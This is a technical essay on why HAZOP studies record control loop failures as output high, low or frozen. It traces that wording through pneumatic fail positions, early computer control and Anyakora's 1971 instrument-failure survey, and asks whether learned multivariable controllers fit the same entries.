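# Why process HAZOP records control loop failure as output high, low or frozen, and whether learned controllers fit

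## How a HAZOP records a control loop failure

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a team review of the design of a chemical plant or similar facility. The team goes through the drawings section by section, asks how conditions could depart from what the designers intended, and records the possible causes and consequences. The British company ICI developed the method in the 1960s, according to the IChemE Safety Centre's *Effective revalidation of risk assessments* (2024). Primatech, a process safety firm, calls it the most commonly used method of its kind in the world.

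HAZOP teams often list failures of automatic control among the causes. They usually record the control loop's output as going high, going low or freezing, which means staying where it was. That wording fits hardware that measures one quantity and moves one valve. Some plants now run controllers that move several valves together by a rule learned from data, and it is not clear that the same entries describe how these controllers fail.

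### A level loop on a tank

A 20 m³ tank, for example, receives liquid from the unit upstream at 10 m³ an hour and drains through a control valve in the outlet line. A control loop keeps the tank half full. Its transmitter turns the measured level into a standard signal. Its controller compares that signal with the wanted value, called the set point, and calculates an output that positions the valve. An electronic transmitter sends 4 mA for an empty tank and 20 mA for a full one, so a half-full tank gives 12 mA. Older loops used air pressure instead, commonly 3 to 15 lb/in². According to guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), some purely pneumatic systems may still be in operation.

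The controller must also act in the right direction. The valve here opens as its signal rises, and it must open wider when the tank level rises, so the output has to rise with the measurement. The Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL) design standard *Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006) calls this direct action; under reverse action, the output falls as the measurement rises. The same valve in the inlet line would need a reverse-acting controller. The designer chooses the valve's fail position, and this valve closes if it loses air or signal.

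Most controllers respond to how long an error has lasted as well as to its size. A common rule is

output = starting output + K × (e + (1/T) × ∫ e dt)

where e is the measured level minus the set point, K is the gain and T is the integral time. The integral term keeps the output moving for as long as any error remains. If e stays constant, the output travels at a steady K × e / T until it reaches the end of its range. With K = 1 and T = 10 minutes, an error of 5 percentage points moves the output by half a point a minute. In a healthy loop the level soon responds and the error dies away. In a faulty one the error may never die away, and the output then goes all the way to one end.

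### From guide word to worksheet row

BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), the British text of the first international standard on the method, sets out the procedure. A second edition, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), has since replaced it. The team divides the plant into parts, typically a stretch of pipe or a vessel, and states the design intent of each, meaning the behaviour the designer wants. It then combines a guide word such as NO, MORE, LESS or REVERSE with a quantity such as flow or level to give a deviation, such as "more level". The team looks for the deviation's causes and consequences, notes the safeguards already in the design, and agrees on an action where they seem too weak. It records each such chain in a row of the worksheet.

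The rows for the tank's level loop could look like this. The times assume that the valve passes 10 m³ an hour when half open and 20 m³ an hour when fully open.

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less level | Level loop fails, output high; outlet valve opens fully | Tank empties in about 1 hour; gas enters the outlet line | Low-level trip closes a separate shutoff valve | Confirm that the trip has its own transmitter |
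| More level | Level loop fails, output low; outlet valve closes | Tank fills in about 1 hour and overflows | High-level trip stops the feed | Confirm that the trip has its own transmitter |
| More or less level | Level loop fails, output frozen; outlet valve stays half open | None while the feed is steady; if the feed rises to 12 m³ an hour, tank fills in about 5 hours | Same trips; operator's rounds | Check how operators would notice a frozen loop |

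The failures in the high and low rows quickly cause an accident on their own. The frozen failure causes one only if the feed also changes, and the direction of that change determines whether the tank overflows or runs dry. This may be why a frozen entry is easy to leave out. No guide word corresponds to it, and a team searching for single causes of "more level" will think of a closed valve well before one that has stopped moving. This explanation is an inference from the method, but it is consistent with the standard's own example, BSI's worksheet for an oil vaporizer (a furnace that boils oil in a coil). The worksheet lists "Failure of flow controller FC" as a cause of more oil flow. Only the deviation, more flow, indicates the direction of the failure, and the worksheet has no frozen entry.

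A sample study by the consultancy Kenexis, *HAZOP Worksheets* (2014), includes the direction of failure in the cause itself. It covers a separator, a vessel in which gas and liquid part, rated at 1,200 psig. The liquid leaves through a level control valve to a second vessel rated at only 75 psig. If the level loop fails with the valve "too much closed", liquid backs up into the gas export line, and Kenexis gives the event a safety severity of 0. If the loop fails with the valve "too much open", the liquid drains away and high-pressure gas blows through into the weaker vessel, which could rupture, and the severity is 5. An entry of just "level control fails" would not distinguish spoiled product from an explosion.

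The loop appears again when Kenexis examines the second vessel. If the valve is too far closed, that vessel receives too little flow and could fall under vacuum. So a single fault can produce rows in several parts of a study, each worded according to the fault's effect on the part under review.

### What "level control fails" can mean

The rows above treat the loop as a single item. In the tank's control loop, the fault could be in any component, and the path from the fault to the entry is less direct than the wording suggests.

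If the transmitter's signal drops to the value for an empty tank, the direct-acting controller lowers its output, the valve closes and the tank overfills. Some transmitters are designed to send their signal to a preset high or low value when they detect an internal failure. Emerson's Rosemount 2051 pressure transmitter does this, according to a hardware assessment that Emerson publishes.

A stuck transmitter is more awkward because its frozen reading can produce the "output high" row. If it sticks at 55% when the controller's output is also 55%, the error stays at 5 points and the output climbs by half a point a minute until the valve is wide open after 90 minutes. By then the tank has lost a little over 8 of its 11 m³, and it runs dry about 15 minutes later. The display shows 55% throughout. If the transmitter had stuck exactly at the set point, the error would have been zero and the output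 would have stayed constant.

If the valve jams, the tank behaves as in the frozen row, but a rising level drives the controller's output to 100%. An engineer at the control desk would see a high output even though the valve had not moved. "Frozen" therefore means little unless the record specifies whether the reading, the controller's output or the valve is stuck.

The controller itself can also lose power or develop an internal fault, and LANL warns designers that some digital controllers fail in unpredictable ways. Someone can also give the controller a wrong set point, which BSI lists alongside a failed flow controller as a cause of more oil flow. In that case the process goes wrong even though all the equipment works as built.

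Teams merge all this partly because the method leaves component faults to other people. Li (2016), in *The Role of Valves in HAZOP Studies*, writes that the team considers only what happens if a valve does not do its job, and leaves valve specialists to work out why it might not. Li's typical causes are therefore "fails open when required to be closed" and the reverse. BSI similarly distinguishes HAZOP, which starts from deviations of the system, from failure mode and effects analysis, which starts from a component and traces the effects of its faults; where an item is critical, a team can add the second kind of study. Time is probably another reason. Primatech estimates two hours for a simple section of plant and four to six or more for a complex one, which leaves little time to examine the inside of every transmitter.

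Merging the failures into one row makes alarms harder to assess. A high-level alarm that shares the loop's transmitter is useless if the transmitter caused the trouble, but it would still work if the valve had jammed. The merged row doesn't separate these cases, so Kenexis takes the cautious option and marks the alarm as not independent of the loop failure. Kenexis adds no such remark when the same alarm is listed against a different cause of the same overfill, the accidental closing of a shutdown valve.

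Layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which estimates how often hazardous events of the kind a HAZOP finds would occur, also combines different loop failures, giving them a single frequency. Beedle (2020), in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, works through a vessel overfill in which "level control loop failure" is a single cause with 0.1 dangerous failures a year. The number comes from practice under a safety standard, and Beedle doubts that it describes real plants well. At that rate, a site with 200 loops would see a dangerous failure every couple of weeks, and Beedle's informal checks with plant teams put 0.1 near the top of the range. Beedle adds that gradual drift of an instrument or valve is more common than sudden failure and often leaves operators time to correct it. None of the three HAZOP entries is specific to drift, so a HAZOP records a slow drift toward a closed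 valve as "output low", the same as a valve that slams shut.

The components do not contribute equally to that number either. *Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure*, a conference abstract about basic process control systems (BPCS), cites industry experience that the logic solver, the hardware that runs the controller, fails at least a hundred times less often than the sensor or the valve. In an ordinary loop, then, "level control fails" means a failed transmitter or valve about 99 times in 100, and little is lost by saying almost nothing about the controller. A learned controller would not change those hardware faults, so the HAZOP would still need the old rows for them. It would change the control logic, which those rows hardly describe. The hundredfold figure does not apply to that logic, because it covers equipment that stops working, not equipment that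 runs a bad rule correctly.

### Controllers that set several outputs

A multivariable controller sets several outputs together from several measurements. It is typically used in distillation, where the heat supplied at the bottom of a column and the liquid returned at the top each affect the product at both ends, so separate loops can work against each other. In model predictive control, the controller uses an explicit model of the plant to predict the results of possible moves and picks those with the best predicted outcome within stated limits. A learned controller, which may move one valve or many, uses a rule for turning measurements into outputs that came from fitting to data or from trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts its rule toward actions that score well.

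HSE's guidance, which is undated and from an earlier generation of equipment, treats a learning system in direct control of a process as novel and asks for an adequate assessment of the risks. At least one plant has since used such a system. Yokogawa (2022), the Japanese maker of control systems, reported that a reinforcement learning controller had run a distillation column at the chemical company JSR for 35 days. After a field test of almost a year, Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant's owner, by then called ENEOS Materials, would officially adopt the controller. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the level in a tower stable while recovering as much waste heat as possible. The engineers trained the controller on a simulator built from plant data before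 using it on the tower.

If such a controller drives two valves, the three entries produce six rows, because each valve can go high, go low or freeze. But both outputs come from the same rule and can go wrong together. If every output is either healthy or in one of the three failed states, *n* outputs have 4ⁿ − 1 faulty combinations, which is 15 for two valves and more than a million for ten. A list of single failures for ten valves would have 30 rows. BSI acknowledges that HAZOP generally examines parts individually, while a serious hazard may involve several at once. Even the full set of combinations would omit a case that seldom occurs in simple hardware, in which both outputs stay in mid-range and move normally but suit a plant condition other than the present one.

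Recording only the extremes may still be enough, because a valve can only be somewhere between shut and fully open, whatever drives it. The tank fills fastest with the outlet valve shut and empties fastest with it fully open, so a team that has dealt with both extremes has covered every position between them, at least for speed. This seems right for one valve on one tank. With two valves, the worst case may be a combination that no single row contains, and a safeguard that depends on an operator noticing an odd reading may not work when each reading looks normal. How well a cause list made for simple hardware can describe a learned controller depends largely on how widely this bounding argument applies.

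It also depends on what the entries were for, and no known founding document explains them. Their origin has to be pieced together from design papers on loss of air and signal, surveys of instrument failures in working plants, early worksheets and guides, and engineers' models of faults in loops. Much of that evidence is circumstantial. For example, a paper in which designers choose a fail position does not prove that HAZOP teams took their entries from it. The evidence on whether the entries still fit comes from reviews of incidents under computer control and from trials and simulations of learned controllers.

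## Design documents: why loss of air or signal has a direction

A worksheet entry such as "output low" assumes that a faulty loop pushes its valve in a definite direction. That was reasonable on a pneumatic plant. Instruments that run on compressed air have one obvious way to fail, which is to lose their air supply, and their signal then falls to zero. Designers knew where each valve would go when this happened because they had chosen its failure position.

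### Springs and fail positions

In the usual pneumatic control valve, signal air presses on a flexible diaphragm and moves the valve stem against a spring. If the air is lost, the spring returns the stem to one end of its travel, and which end depends on how the engineer has put the parts together. An air-to-open valve closes when it loses air, so engineers call it fail-closed, and they call an air-to-close valve fail-open. Nagy advises in *Introduction to Chemical Process Instrumentation* (1992) that fuel valves should close on loss of air and cooling-water valves can open. Nagy's specification sheet for ordering a control valve has a line for this choice, "Action on power failure (open, close, stay)".

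Those options look very like the three HAZOP entries. A textbook from 1992 is too late to be the source of the entries, but the same options appeared in print much earlier. In *Automatic Control and Instrumentation for Hazardous Processes*, a 1960 paper for an Institution of Chemical Engineers symposium, Isaac wrote that pneumatic valves normally fail in a safe direction because a spring opposes the air. Where designers could not decide whether open or closed was safer, they could fit a safety lock, or stay-put mechanism. Isaac worked for the instrument maker Foxboro-Yoxall. ICI developed HAZOP in the same decade, so its engineers could easily have known this vocabulary, though the paper doesn't show that they borrowed it.

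The paper's example of a stay-put valve is on the gas main of a coke-oven battery. Presumably, too much suction there would draw air into the gas, while too little would let gas escape from the ovens. Isaac did not consider the lock entirely safe, because it holds the valve wherever it was at the moment of failure. Failures often arise from exceptional conditions, in which the valve may already have moved to an extreme to correct a disturbance.

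The warning matters for the "output frozen" row of a worksheet. Suppose a surge in the feed to the 20 m³ tank has driven the outlet valve fully open when the air fails, and the feed then returns to 10 m³ an hour. The locked valve still passes 20 m³ an hour, so a half-full tank runs dry in an hour, just as in the "output high" row. The earlier example of a frozen output looked much milder because the valve had stopped half open.

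The fail position shown on a drawing applies only when the valve itself loses air or signal. A fail-closed fuel valve still opens fully if the controller sends it 15 lb/in², and a transmitter fault can make a working controller do that.

### A furnace that loses its signal

Isaac pointed out that a transmitter may lose its air supply while the valve keeps its own, and used a gas-fired furnace to show the result. The transmitter sends 3 lb/in² at the minimum temperature and 15 lb/in² at the maximum. Without air it sends nothing, which has the same effect on the controller as a very cold furnace, so the controller turns the burners up to maximum. Isaac warned of irreparable damage to the heater.

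The paper gives only the pressures, so the temperatures here are illustrative. If the range is 0 to 1,200 °C, each lb/in² represents 100 °C, and a furnace at a set point of 800 °C gives 3 + 8 = 11 lb/in². When the transmitter loses its air, the signal drops below 3 lb/in², the pressure for 0 °C, so the error is at least 800 °C, or 67% of the range. A controller with a gain of 1 immediately adds 67 percentage points to its output, which takes an output of 50% to the limit of 100%. The integral term would also have taken the output to the limit, but more slowly.

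Isaac's remedy was a reverse-signal transmitter, which sends 15 lb/in² at the minimum temperature and 3 lb/in² at the maximum. A furnace at 800 °C now gives 15 − 8 = 7 lb/in², and a dead transmitter gives the signal for 1,200 °C or more. The designer must also reverse the controller's action, because a rising signal now means that the furnace is cooling and needs more fuel. With both changes, the same broken air line makes the controller cut the fuel, so the plant loses production but the heater survives.

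The choice of transmitter also determines whether an alarm sounds when the air supply fails. According to Isaac, the most common alarm device on pneumatic systems was a pressure switch on the transmitter's output. With the ordinary transmitter, a switch set for 900 °C trips when the pressure rises to 12 lb/in². If the air is lost, the pressure falls to zero and the switch doesn't trip, even as the furnace overheats. With the reverse-signal transmitter, the switch trips when the pressure falls to 6 lb/in², so loss of air triggers the alarm. For the highest safety, Isaac recommends an independent measurement for the alarm, but expects plants to provide one throughout only on the most critical duties, since this would mean duplicating most of their measurements.

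Thermocouples need a different remedy. A thermocouple is a junction of two different metals that produces a small voltage when hot. If its protective pocket burns through, the circuit breaks and the voltage disappears, which would ordinarily look like a cold furnace. Isaac described a "burn out" device that simulates a high temperature when the circuit breaks, so that the fuel valve shuts.

Neither remedy helps in another of the paper's cases. A gas-fired heater warms fluid in a coil, and a thermometer bulb in the flow measures the temperature. If the coil ruptures, flow past the bulb stops, the bulb cools, and the controller opens the gas valve wide. The instruments are all working, so a reverse-signal transmitter would send the correct reversed signal for a cool bulb. Isaac called the automatic controller "a blind device with no power of discretion" and warned that it could make an unusual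 situation worse.

Designers could also set the direction of a failure by choosing which of two flows followed the other. In burners, they usually made the gas flow follow the air flow. If the fan loses power, the air flow drops to zero and the ratio controller cuts the gas to zero too. If the air followed the gas instead, gas would keep entering a furnace that had no air to burn it.

### The sign rule

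All these cases follow from multiplying a few signs. Let *f* be +1 if a fault drives the transmitter's signal high and −1 if it drives the signal low. Let *C* be +1 for a direct-acting controller and −1 for a reverse-acting one, and let *V* be +1 for an air-to-open valve and −1 for an air-to-close valve. Then

direction of flow = f × C × V

where +1 means more flow and −1 means less. In the furnace with the ordinary transmitter, lost air gives *f* = −1, the controller is reverse-acting, and the fuel valve is air-to-open. The product is (−1) × (−1) × (+1) = +1, or more fuel. With the reverse-signal transmitter, *C* becomes +1 and the product becomes −1. A HAZOP team can do this from the drawings and instrument specifications, without knowing what broke inside the transmitter.

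The rule becomes simpler once one adds that the loop must work when it is healthy. Let *T* be +1 for a direct-acting transmitter and −1 for a reverse-signal one, and let *P* be +1 if more flow through the valve raises the measured quantity and −1 if it lowers it. A working loop opposes any disturbance, so the signs around it must satisfy

T × C × V × P = −1

The fault moves the real temperature, pressure or level in the direction f × C × V × P. Since the loop condition makes C × V × P equal to −T,

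direction of the real quantity = −f × T

A lost signal from a direct-acting transmitter always drives the real quantity up, and a lost signal from a reverse-acting transmitter always drives it down. The direction does not depend on the controller or the valve. This derivation agrees with LANL's design standard, which calls for reverse-acting sensors where a high value is unsafe and direct-acting sensors where a low value is unsafe.

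One of LANL's drawings shows a heat exchanger with a direct-acting temperature transmitter, a reverse-acting controller and two choices of valve: air-to-open for steam or air-to-close for refrigerant. If the transmitter's signal disappears, the steam valve opens or the refrigerant valve closes, so the temperature rises in either case.

For the furnace, with an air-to-open fuel valve, the rule gives the following results.

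| Fault | Ordinary transmitter | Reverse-signal transmitter |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitter alone loses air | Fuel valve opens fully | Fuel valve closes |
| Fuel valve loses air, alone or with the whole plant | Fuel valve closes | Fuel valve closes |
| Thermocouple circuit breaks, no burnout device | Fuel valve opens fully | Fuel valve opens fully |
| Thermocouple circuit breaks, burnout device fitted | Fuel valve closes | Fuel valve closes |

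The position of a fault along the signal path matters as much as its type. Where a designer wants reverse action but cannot buy a reverse-acting transmitter, LANL advises reversing the signal as early in the loop as possible, because a reversing relay protects only against signal loss downstream of itself. If the signal is lost before it reaches the relay, the relay puts out its maximum, which in the furnace is the signal for extreme cold.

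The rule predicts which way a fault will push the process but not how fast, and a slow fault can go unnoticed. Suppose the ordinary furnace transmitter drifts low by 0.1 lb/in² a day. The controller adds a little fuel each day to bring the signal back to 11 lb/in². After ten days the display still shows 800 °C while the furnace is at 900 °C. The temperature has risen, as the rule predicts, but the controller's output is still far from its limit. LANL notes that an alarm for an abnormally low signal detects only an abrupt loss, and recommends a second alarm circuit connected directly to the sensor.

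The algebra also requires *C* to have a single fixed sign. In a single-loop controller, the engineer fixes the sign by setting the action to direct or reverse. A multivariable controller has a separate sign for each pair of measurement and output, so one dead transmitter may open one valve and close another. If the controller is linear, an engineer can still read those signs from its table of gains. A learned controller may have no such table. Its output could rise with a measurement in one operating region and fall with it in another, and a dead transmitter takes the reading to the bottom of its range, where the training data may contain few examples. The drawing alone would not show which way the valves would move. An engineer could test this by feeding the failed reading to the controller in a simulator, but the result would apply only to the plant conditions tested.

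### Electrical signals and the live zero

Electronic loops kept the "live zero" of pneumatic loops, which means that the lowest valid signal is well above zero. On the 4 to 20 mA scale, 0 mA can only come from a fault, so a dead transmitter is recognisable. But a simple controller still responds to 0 mA as it would to an extremely low measurement, and the furnace overheats as before.

Wiring is more complicated because wires can break or touch. A four-wire transmitter has one pair of wires for power and another for the signal. In its standard, LANL expects breaks, short circuits and earth faults on either pair to cause a loss of signal, and partial shorts to lower it. Certain shorts between power and signal wires could produce a false high signal, but LANL considers that unlikely.

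A two-wire transmitter draws its power through the same two wires that carry its signal. A break in the wires stops the current, while a short across the terminals bypasses the transmitter and lets the current rise past 20 mA. The same instrument can fail in either direction, and reversing its action cannot make both directions safe. A fuse can help by turning a full short into a break. But intrinsically safe circuits, which limit electrical energy so that a fault cannot ignite flammable gas, often contain resistors that keep the fault current only moderately above the normal range. LANL warns that a fuse that blows at such a current may be hard to find.

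Some sensors have the same problem. A thermistor's resistance falls as it gets hotter, so a broken circuit looks like extreme cold and a short looks like extreme heat. LANL concludes that the device is not fail-safe, although it appears to offer the reverse action that a designer would want on a furnace. A thermocouple produces its own voltage, which a break or a short can remove.

Where a transmitter could fail high or low, the designer can stop relying on the direction of failure. LANL describes using three transmitters with a selector that passes on the middle signal. If reverse-signal transmitters on the furnace send 7.0, 7.1 and 0 lb/in², the controller receives 7.0. If the third sends 15 lb/in² instead, the controller receives 7.1. The loop keeps working in both cases, and an alarm compares each transmitter's signal with the selected one to identify the faulty transmitter.

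Transmitters that detect their own faults need a standard way to signal them over an analog wire. NE 43, a recommendation from NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industries, provides one. NAMUR's *NE 43 has been revised* (2021) explains that a fault signal lets the control system limit the effects early. In the 2003 edition, according to Beckhoff's *NAMUR basic information*, measurements occupy 3.8 to 20.5 mA, and a current of 3.6 mA or less, or 21.0 mA or more, indicates a fault. The 2021 edition added a safety margin for detecting these signals and addressed how transmitters behave while they start up. The signal helps only if the control system is programmed to act on it, because a plain controller would treat 21 mA as a measurement about 6% above the top of the range.

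Under this scheme, the direction of a detected fault is a setting. Vaisala's *Default mA output value*, a guide page for an optical instrument that can measure concentration, describes a choice of low or high fault output, such as 3.0 or 22 mA. When the output carries a concentration, faults as different as a short circuit, a missing sensor and a coated prism all produce the same current. A HAZOP team that knows the setting can therefore predict the direction of more faults than it could for a pneumatic transmitter. However, a technician may fit a replacement with the opposite setting, which would switch *f* between −1 and +1 without any change to the piping drawing.

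### Outputs that hold their last value

Loss of air explains "high" and "low" better than it explains "frozen", because a spring-opposed valve moves when its air supply fails unless someone has added a lock. Early control computers held their outputs for a separate reason.

In direct digital control, one computer replaces many separate controllers and calculates their outputs in turn. Bennett (2002), in *Control and the Digital Computer*, dates the first such systems to 1962. Monsanto began a three-month trial at Texas City in March, and ICI started up a system with 224 measurements and 98 control loops at its soda ash plant in Fleetwood in November.

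Each valve needed a steady signal while the computer was busy with the other loops. *Direct digital control at the threshold* (Kloch and Schoeffler, 1964) states that every channel to a conventional pneumatic valve required an analog memory to store the signal between updates. A stepping motor needed no memory, because it moves one step for each pulse and stays where it is until the next. *Industrial Process Control Apparatus* (Lawler, 1971), a Foxboro patent first filed in 1965, used a capacitor as the memory. The computer in a typical system would work through 100 loops every second, spending at most 10 milliseconds on each, and the capacitor's charge maintained the valve signal for the rest of the second.

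If such a computer stopped, its outputs would tend to stay where they were because no new signal arrived. Designers also chose this response to failure deliberately. Aiken's *Building Reliability Into Digital Process Control Systems* describes a computer that adjusted the set points of ordinary controllers. The undated article can be no earlier than 1958, when a merger created Aiken's employer, Thompson-Ramo-Wooldridge. Before calculating each new output, the computer worked through a test problem. If it failed, it could go idle and warn the operator while all outputs kept their last calculated values. A sudden loss of power would leave no time for a test, so Aiken suggested a solenoid valve to hold the existing air pressure until the operator took over.

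Smith (1970), in *Digital Control of Industrial Processes*, wrote that designers normally arranged for a computer failure to leave "all outputs … frozen at their most recent valid values", and that the output of a single loop should also freeze if one of the loop's components failed. The idea persisted in later controllers. The US military's criteria for boiler controls, *UFC 3-430-11*, call for a failed controller with no backup to switch to manual, hold its last output and raise an alarm.

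"Frozen" may therefore mean either that a stay-put mechanism is holding the valve or that a stopped computer is holding the controller's output. In the second case, the transmitter may still show the true level. An operator watching the tank could then see the level move while the output fails to respond, which is much easier to diagnose than a stuck transmitter.

How well a frozen output holds its value depends on the memory. Lawler's capacitor had to hold its signal for a second without significant drift, and the patent includes switches to limit charge leakage. Over several hours the signal might well drift. In Braytenbah's Westinghouse patent, *Steam Turbine System With Digital Computer Position Control Having Improved Automatic-manuel Interaction*, digital registers avoid this by preserving the last valid valve set points through a computer power failure. An output that holds steady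 throughout an outage may still jump when power returns. Most digital controllers offer several ways to restart, and LANL warns that some combinations of settings could produce unexpected and unsafe operation.

Computer control also meant that more loops could fail together. Kloch and Schoeffler contrasted an analog controller, whose failure disables one loop, with a computer, whose failure can shut down the whole process. If the outputs at Fleetwood held on failure, 98 loops could have frozen at once, some perhaps in positions suited to a disturbance that was just ending. A plant-wide loss of air also moves many valves together, but mostly to positions that designers chose for that event. To guard against computer failure, many early systems had backup analog controllers on critical loops. Bennett reports that manufacturers modified electronic controllers to take over automatically if the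 computer failed to update an output in time.

None of these design papers connects HAZOP with the Fleetwood computer, although ICI ran the computer and developed HAZOP. The stay-put valve, already in print in 1960, could have supplied the idea of a frozen output without any computer. Perhaps the closest early match to the HAZOP entries is Aiken's list of instrument faults that a computer could check for: "hardover conditions", readings that do not fluctuate when they should, and excessive drift in calibration. The list covers high, low and frozen, and adds drift, which HAZOP entries leave out, but it describes faulty readings rather than outputs.

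### Missing frequencies

A team can know which way a fault pushes a valve without knowing how often the fault occurs. Isaac wrote that mechanical failure of instruments generally follows exceptional conditions, such as over-range or excessive corrosion, but gave no count. Most of the numbers in the early computer papers are targets. Aiken calculated that a computer with 6,000 active parts would average a month between failures only if the average part lasted 6,000 months, or 500 years. Kloch and Schoeffler reported that users wanted computers to be available 99.95% of the time, which allows about four hours of downtime a year, and judged that existing machines would have to become ten times more reliable to meet this target.

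Design papers also concentrate on faults that a designer can do something about, such as loss of air, which has a cheap remedy. LANL's standard excludes internal instrument failures and valves that keep their last position, so it leaves out many of the ways a real loop could freeze. No spring determines the outcome when a transmitter's connection is blocked or a valve's stem sticks. Only maintenance records can show whether such faults were rarer than a lost signal, and engineers who surveyed working plants counted them from those records.

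## Plant surveys: how instruments failed in service

Before 1971, few published figures existed on how often instruments failed in chemical plants, and most came from the UK Atomic Energy Authority. Anyakora (1971) collected a much larger set from three working sites for a doctoral thesis at Loughborough University of Technology, *Malfunction of Process Instruments and Its Detection Using a Process Control Computer*. The thesis began as a study of how a control computer might learn, and narrowed to how a computer might detect faults in its own instruments. Anyakora published the survey as a journal paper the same year, with G. F. M. Engel and the thesis supervisor, F. P. Lees.

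The survey shows which parts of a loop failed most often. It gives much less information about whether they failed high, low or frozen, because the people who filled in repair records wrote down what was broken or looked wrong, and seldom what the signal did.

### How the survey counted failures

The survey covered about 9,500 instruments and 4,500 instrument-years (one instrument-year is one instrument in service for one year). Most of the instruments (7,998) were at Works A, which made heavy organic chemicals and used mainly pneumatic equipment. Works B made inorganic chemicals and Works C made glass. Anyakora withheld the companies' names.

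The faults came from job sheets, which each site used to request and record instrument repairs. An instrument had failed if it was "not working to the process operator's satisfaction". At Works A, an operator's complaint counted as a failure even if the instrument fitter found nothing wrong, unless the fitter could show that the instrument was healthy. If the operator was unsure, the fitter had to find a fault for it to count. Anyakora counted a calibration request as a failure only if the error was large, which meant about 2% of full scale, 2 °C or 0.1 pH. By these rules, 77% of the faults at Works A were failures and the other 23% were "incidents". The job sheets at the other two sites did not allow this distinction, so the published rates include both.

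Each rate is the number of faults divided by the instrument-years. Works A had 1,330 control valves, and in 0.477 years, or about 25 weeks, they had 359 faults:

359 / (1,330 × 0.477) = 0.57 faults per valve per year

Only 327 of those faults came from sheets that named the valve. Where a sheet named only the control loop, Anyakora divided the faults among the loop's parts in proportion to the faults already assigned to each. This changed little at Works A but nearly doubled the count for flow instruments at Works C, from 53 to 103. Plant staff evidently often recorded a failure much as a HAZOP team does, as a loop that did not work.

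### Dirty fluids and lost air

The parts of a flow loop contributed unequally to the failure rates for all three sites. The transmitter in such a loop usually measures the pressure drop across an orifice plate, a plate with a hole that restricts the flow. Two small pipes called impulse lines connect the transmitter to the main pipe, one on each side of the plate.

| Item | Faults | Instrument-years | Faults a year |
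|---|---|---|---|
| Differential pressure flow transmitter | 559 | 324 | 1.73 |
| Impulse lines (one pair counts as one item) | 416 | 539 | 0.77 |
| Control valve | 447 | 747 | 0.60 |
| Controller | 164 | 575 | 0.29 |
| Controller setting | 84 | 609 | 0.14 |

A loop with one of each of the four pieces of equipment would have about 3.4 faults a year, more than thirty times the 0.1 dangerous failures a year in Beedle's LOPA example. But the survey counted anything that dissatisfied an operator, including leaks and requests for checks, and most such faults would not have endangered the plant.

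Controllers had the lowest rate of the four, but valves failed only about twice as often and transmitters about six times as often, so the controller accounted for roughly one fault in twelve. The claim that a logic solver fails at least a hundred times less often than a sensor or valve presumably describes later, digital equipment. *The Detection of Malfunction Using a Process Computer* (Bellingham, 1975), a second Loughborough thesis, gives overlapping ranges from several sources, with 0.25 to 0.60 faults a year for control valves and 0.29 to 0.38 for controllers.

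Dirt was the main reason for the differences. At Works A, instruments that measured pressure, level or flow in contact with process fluid, grouped with a few flame detectors, averaged 1.15 faults each per year. Controllers, valve positioners, pressure switches and other devices that were mostly exposed only to clean instrument air averaged 0.31. Control valves fell between the two groups, and Anyakora listed them separately. They averaged 0.17 faults a year in clean fluids and 0.89 in dirty ones, while differential pressure transmitters averaged 0.39 and 1.91.

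A valve handling clean fluid failed less often than the average controller at the same site, which had 0.26 faults a year. If the impulse lines are excluded, the controller would account for nearly a third of the faults in a clean flow loop. The samples are small, with 17 faults on the clean valves and five on the clean transmitters, but they suggest that much of the controllers' good record came from their location.

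Loss of air, the failure that designers had planned for most carefully, was uncommon. At Works A, each air supply failed 0.046 times a year and each pneumatic connection 0.014 times. If those averages applied to control valves, loss of air would explain 0.06 of their 0.57 faults a year, or about a tenth. The fail position marked on a drawing therefore applied to only a small share of valve faults. A safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) still reminds plant staff that valves can also stick because of rust or dirt, or lose a mechanical part. In its example, the linkage between a valve and its positioner broke, and the valve stayed closed.

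### Blocked lines

Only the job sheets from Works A described faults in enough detail to count some of them by type. Of 364 impulse-line failures, 194 were blockages and 99 were leaks. Of 359 control valve faults, 23 were blockages and 53 were leaks, leaving almost four-fifths unclassified.

A blocked impulse line can freeze a reading because it traps the pressure at the transmitter. Suppose the pressure is 500 kPa before the orifice plate and 480 kPa after it, so the transmitter reads the difference, 20 kPa. If both lines block, those pressures stay trapped and the reading remains at 20 kPa even if the flow changes.

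If only the upstream line blocks, the reading can go high or low. The transmitter compares a trapped 500 kPa with the live pressure downstream. If the downstream pressure falls by 10 kPa, to 470 kPa, the difference becomes 30 kPa and the reading goes off the top of the scale. If it rises by 20 kPa, the reading drops to zero. Dirt can therefore make the reading high, low or frozen, depending on which line it blocks and how the process changes next. Designers can't fix the direction in advance with a spring or a choice of transmitter, as they can for loss of air.

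Anyakora tested the case of two blocked lines in the laboratory by freezing the water in the impulse lines of an orifice plate with solid carbon dioxide. The flow through the plate was turbulent, and a computer recorded the transmitter's signal five times a second. With the lines clear, the turbulence made the signal fluctuate. With the lines frozen, the signal's total power, a measure of how strongly it fluctuates, was about a tenth as large. A computer could check for this reduced fluctuation, much as Aiken had proposed. An operator would have a harder time noticing the fault because the measured value could still be plausible. Some of the job sheets show that such faults were eventually noticed when steam meters still showed a flow after the steam had stopped.

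A frozen reading usually drives the controller's output to one end of its range, as with the stuck transmitter on the tank. The many blockages in the survey therefore support the "output high" and "output low" rows of a worksheet more than the "output frozen" row.

### Sticking valves

Valve failures are better evidence for "frozen", if the word refers to the valve's position. In an earlier survey at a site that Anyakora could not report on fully, about half of the valve failures involved a sticking stem or a blocked body. Friction in the packing around the stem was a common cause. This friction increased when a valve stood still for hours, so the valve might not move when the process next needed it to.

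Valves often stuck only partially. Anyakora obtained records from a soda plant at Winnington, where a computer compared each valve's demanded position with its actual position. In 1967 some of the plant's cooling valves were sticking. The engineers had set the valves to stand 2% open when the demanded position was zero, but many of the faulty ones stood between 5% and 37% open. Anyakora noted that the fault might have gone unnoticed if such a valve had been working at around 50% open.

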